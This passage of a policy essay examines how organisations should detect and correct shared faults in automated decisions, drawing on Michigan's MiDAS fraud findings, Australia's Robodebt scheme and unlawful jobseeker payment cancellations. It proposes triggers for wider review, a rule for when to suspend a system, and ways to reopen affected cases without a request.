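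The GDPR has no grace period like Colorado's 60 days, although regulators may issue a reprimand or an order instead of a fine. Companies in Colorado get the 60 days only if the attorney general decides that the violation can be cured. Davis Wright Tremaine says the grace period ends on 1 January 2030, while Barnes & Thornburg says it lasts through 2030.

Token reviews are hard to cure on a large scale. Suppose the attorney general finds that the lender gave 3,857 people token reviews in one month. Redoing them properly would take about 1,930 hours. Ten reviewers have 2,400 hours in 60 days, so they could finish only by neglecting most of the 12,000 new requests that arrived in the meantime. A second review would also come too late for some people, such as a tenant who has already moved out.

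Timestamps could help the attorney general show that a violation was knowing or repeated, and a company loses the grace period for such violations. A manager who received monthly figures showing two-minute reviews would struggle to claim ignorance. Violations count as deceptive trade practices, and Colorado's consumer protection law allows a penalty of up to $20,000 for each one. If every token review were a separate violation, the theoretical maximum for that month would be about $77 million.

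For now, none of this is available. According to Moore & Van Allen, xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December 2026, to ask the federal court to block the act. The order pausing enforcement in the meantime, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, covers alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court's ruling. If the order stays as it is, the attorney general could not later penalise a company for token reviews carried out in that period.

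## When many decisions are wrong in the same way

A careful reviewer can overturn a mistaken refusal without fixing its cause. Suppose a software update makes the lender's system count cleared debts as open, causing 4,000 of its 40,000 monthly refusals. If 15% of those 4,000 people ask for a review, the lender receives 600 requests about the same fault. If 30 reviewers share them equally, each would see 20 a month, about one per working day, and could correct them all without noticing a pattern.

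Those reviews would take 300 hours, and the system would wrongly refuse another 4,000 people the next month. After a year, even perfect reviewers would have corrected only 7,200 refusals, because the other 40,800 applicants would never have asked for a review. Benefit systems in Michigan and Australia have both repeated the same error across many cases.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency was short of money after the recession and had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). According to the Michigan Supreme Court, MiDAS looked for discrepancies in people's records and sent them a questionnaire. If someone did not answer within ten days, the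 system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The state could then take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, some from as early as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Many of the accused had presumably stopped claiming long before and had no reason to check for messages from the agency.

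By August 2015 the system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. An initial state review found that 93% of those it checked were wrong (Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017)). Lawsuits and the state auditor had helped expose the problem. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the auditor found only 8% of appeals had upheld the fraud finding. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time.

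The agency then reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed, which few organisations do. It reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 fraud penalties (71%) and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The unappealed decisions were therefore wrong somewhat less often than the appealed ones, but most were still wrong. Correcting only the appealed cases would have left those 44,000 penalties in place.

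Human involvement in the original decision helped, but many fraud findings were still wrong. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that 85% of the findings the system made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which staff had some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference.

Compensation for the harm took much longer than the refunds. Claimants sued in 2015, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages. A judge gave final approval about fifteen months later, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. Some people whom the system had wrongly accused did not qualify for the settlement (Michigan Public, 2022).

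### Robodebt and the rulings that changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, compared the income that benefit claimants had reported with their annual income in tax records. When the figures differed and the government had no better evidence, it spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives an income of A$500 every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits.

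The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). Some people never contested their debts because disadvantage, disability or distress kept them from answering the letters, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

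Individual appeals did find the fault. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled against debts based on averaging, and other members later did the same. The Department of Human Services did not appeal, and it kept using averaging on everyone else. According to The Canberra Times, a royal commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". An appeal would have gone to a higher tier of the tribunal, where the outcome would have been public, so not appealing kept the department's losses out of public view.

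In 2020 the government eventually decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, whether or not the person had requested a review, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts. This probably cancelled some debts that people did owe, since a bad calculation doesn't prove that a person owed nothing. But to find those debts, officials would have had to reconstruct the fortnightly earnings of hundreds of thousands of people, in some cases from many years earlier.

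Compensation has been less automatic. A first class action settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022. The royal commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had lacked, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. People had to register to claim any of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 did. Even if the government had taken money from all of them, they would be only a third of the 381,000.

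### A discretion that nobody used

The third case is smaller but the hardest for a review system to catch. Australian job seekers can lose their benefits if they repeatedly fail to complete required tasks, such as attending appointments. Until April 2022, if an official found that someone at the last stage of this process had no reasonable excuse, the official had to impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so the official also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate in that person's circumstances.

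Neither the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) nor Services Australia, which pays the benefits, changed its procedures or software. When an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment at once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). They affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, who each lost four weeks' income.

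A person did talk to the job seeker in these cases and judged the excuse. An auditor who checked that decision could have found it correct every time. Services Australia's quality checks were unlikely to catch the fault either, because they looked for decisions that broke the law, and both agencies believed the automatic step was lawful. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else.

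DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. The ombudsman considered this far too slow and thought DEWR had apparently chosen to leave the risk with job seekers instead of taking it on itself.

DEWR then reviewed the 964 people's cases one by one. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of them, at an average of about A$1,440. It reasoned that people who would have lost their payment even after a lawful decision had suffered no loss. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) called the process unfair because people had to find old evidence to dispute a refusal or claim further losses after a mistake that was not theirs. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation.

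A separate software fault affected a much more common type of cancellation, for people who did not get back in touch within four weeks of a warning. The system generally cancelled their payments too early. There were more than 80,000 such cancellations in a single year before DEWR paused them in September 2024, according to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026). These cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026. The cancellations that require discretion remain paused until Services Australia has human decision-makers in place. Duggan expects this to happen in early 2027, according to *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*.

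### Objections to relying on individual review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. Such a policy can make matters worse, because an agency can point to the human as a reason to trust a faulty system. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a system before adopting it and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether the agency may go ahead.

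The experiments on automation bias and the 44% error rate among Michigan's staff-assisted findings partly support Green's view of what people can do. However, Green writes mainly about people who oversee or take part in decisions. A reviewer who has the applicant's objection and closing statement knows where to look for errors, unlike an overseer who has only a score.

Green's point about legitimacy applies more directly to reviews. An organisation can correct the decisions of the few people who complain, cite those corrections as evidence that its safeguards work, and leave everyone else's decisions unchanged. The department behind Robodebt could lose in the tribunal repeatedly with little consequence, because each loss cancelled only one person's debt.

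Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. He considers several possible grounds for one, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and finds that none justifies it. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In Michigan, a claimant with that right could have challenged the error rate of the whole system instead of a single accusation, and a win could have helped everybody.

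This would have been a better remedy for MiDAS than tens of thousands of separate appeals. It would probably have done less for the 964 job seekers, because the law required a person to consider circumstances that the system did not take into account, and more accurate software would not have supplied that judgment. Someone also has to measure the error rate before anyone can sue over it, and in Michigan the appeals gave an early warning.

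### What individual review can still do

Kaminski and Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should have an individual right to contest automated decisions, alongside regulators' oversight of whole systems. They model the right on due process, the legal tradition that someone facing a serious decision should get notice and a chance to answer. On this view, a fair hearing has value even for a person who loses. An audit could fix the system that accused a Michigan claimant of fraud, but the claimant might still have no chance to answer the accusation.

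The people affected by a decision can also have information that the system lacks. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by job seekers who were already at risk of a penalty, and rejected 27% of the allegations after talking to the person. The most common reasons were medical conditions and confusion about what the person had to do. In a separate set of 3,820 assessments, the agency found that 51% of people could not meet the requirements in their job plans, and in about 60% of those cases the main reason was something they had not disclosed before.

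These figures are good evidence for talking to people, but they give weaker support for doing so only when people ask. Services Australia held the conversations routinely, without anyone having to request a review. Even so, the ombudsman found that the outcomes it examined depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves. A right that people must invoke would probably favour articulate people even more.

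Reviews can also expose faults, as Carney's rulings did more than two years before Robodebt ended, but nothing forced the department to apply the reasoning in those rulings to other cases. Individual review is worth keeping as a way to hear people and detect faults, but it needs a separate procedure for correcting the faults reviewers find for everyone affected.

### When to look beyond the individual case

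Counting overrides would have caught only some of these faults, so an organisation needs several triggers for a wider check. The numbers in the table are suggestions to test.

| Signal | What the organisation should do | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Objections with the same cause rise well above their usual number | Examine the rule behind them within days | The lender's faulty update |
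| Ten overrides have the same cause, even without a rise | Examine 50 random decisions under that rule that nobody challenged | MiDAS |
| A court or tribunal rejects the method, not just one result | Appeal, or stop using the method on anyone, within 28 days | Robodebt |
| The relevant law changes | Compare every automated step with the new wording before it takes effect | The jobseeker cancellations |

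To use the first trigger, the lender has to record the cause of each objection when it arrives. Suppose it usually gets 20 objections a month about cleared debts. If these arrive independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.5, so a count above 33 would be very unusual. The faulty update adds about 29 objections per working day once people start to respond, so the count would pass 33 on the second day. If the lender counted overrides instead and had a month's backlog, it would discover the fault about a month later, after another 4,000 wrong refusals.

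The second trigger uses a fixed number because a fault that has existed from the start causes no rise. Reading 50 files takes 25 hours at half an hour each. If Michigan had sampled 50 of its unappealed fraud penalties, about 35 would have been wrong, implying a true error rate of roughly 57% to 83%. That range is wide but more than enough to justify stopping. A sample with no errors would be less conclusive, because the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

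Agencies will dislike the 28-day rule because a lower tribunal can be wrong and its ruling usually binds only the parties. An agency that disagrees can appeal, but it should not be able to accept the loss quietly and keep deciding cases the same way. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended setting up systems to bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and publishing first-tier decisions with wider legal significance. Both measures would make a ruling harder to overlook, but a department could still choose not to act on it.

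### When to suspend the system

An organisation usually has to decide whether to suspend a system before it is certain of the fault. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *H* the weekly harm from continuing if it is, and *C* the weekly harm from suspending a system that turns out to be sound. Suspension does less expected harm when

*p > C ÷ (C + H)*

If leaving a faulty system running would do three times as much harm as suspending a sound one, the organisation should suspend the system whenever the probability of a fault is above 25%.

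If DEWR had paused the cancellations, it could still have imposed lawful ones later, but a job seeker who lost four weeks' income might also have lost a home. *H* was therefore probably much larger than *C*. The ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but was clear that it should have acted promptly on the draft advice in March 2024. By the formula, DEWR probably should have stopped in September, unless it had good reason to think the outside lawyers were wrong.

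Some work can continue during a suspension. The lender could turn off the rule about debts and have people decide the 4,000 applications it affects each month, which would take about 670 hours at ten minutes each. A benefit agency could keep investigating suspected fraud but stop collecting money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) says it has delayed collection while an appeal is pending, but this protects only people who appeal. When many decisions share a fault, the pause should cover everyone the fault may have affected.

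The organisation should also tell its regulator and the public when it suspends a system. DEWR made no announcement when it stopped the cancellations and did not brief the ombudsman for almost five months. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning at least one job seeker that the next failure could lead to a cancellation.

### Reopening cases without a request

Once the lender has found the fault, it should search its records for every decision that used the faulty rule and rerun those cases with the rule corrected. It can do this only if it recorded which rules and data contributed to each refusal. People whom the corrected system would approve should get an offer without having to ask, and the rest should get a new notice with a new right to review.

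Someone should check a sample by hand before the letters go out, since a bulk correction is itself a set of automated decisions. When DEWR repaired two earlier software errors, it created a third, which imposed 99 wrongful penalties on 73 people.

Some cases need evidence that no longer exists. When the organisation caused the problem, the missing evidence should normally count against it, as it did when Australia cancelled the averaged debts. A lender cannot approve a refused loan just because evidence is missing, since a loan the applicant cannot afford would do them more harm. It can offer a new decision based on current information and correct any record of the refusal that other lenders might see.

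DEWR now uses its own data to identify people who probably lost money through the other unlawful cancellations. Since October 2026 it has been inviting them in batches to claim compensation, but they still have to apply. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* explains that a written statement is usually enough evidence for the lost benefit itself, which is a clear improvement on asking for documents from years ago.

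DEWR could go further by automatically paying the lost benefit when its records show the person was eligible, and inviting claims for other losses in the same letter. The ombudsman criticised DEWR for paying some of the 964 people first and then making them start a separate claim for anything more. A single letter would avoid most of the delay this caused, and people who never replied would still get the lost benefit.

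Correcting the shared fault also shortens the queue. The lender would receive 600 fewer requests a month, which would free up the time of two and a half reviewers, and the rerun would settle most of the waiting requests about cleared debts. If the fault had lasted a year, though, the lender would have to write to the 40,800 people who never asked for a review. Even if only 5% replied with questions or new evidence, it would receive 2,040 messages, so it should spread the letters over several months and start with the people likely to have lost the most.
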